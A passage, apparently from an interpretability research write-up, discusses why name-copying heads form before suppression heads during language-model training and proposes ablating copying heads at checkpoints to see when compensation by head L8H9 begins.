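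They also don't explain why copying comes first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model copies names, or that the order may depend on the training data. Slowing the development of copying during training would help distinguish these possibilities, since suppression should also develop later if it depends on copying.

A researcher could find out when compensation begins by ablating the copying heads at each of the same checkpoints and measuring how later components respond. If compensation comes from heads that suppress what the copying heads write, it should be weak at step 2,000 and grow quickly over the next thousand steps. If it is already strong at step 2,000, L8H9 can't be its source, because that head was still almost inactive then.
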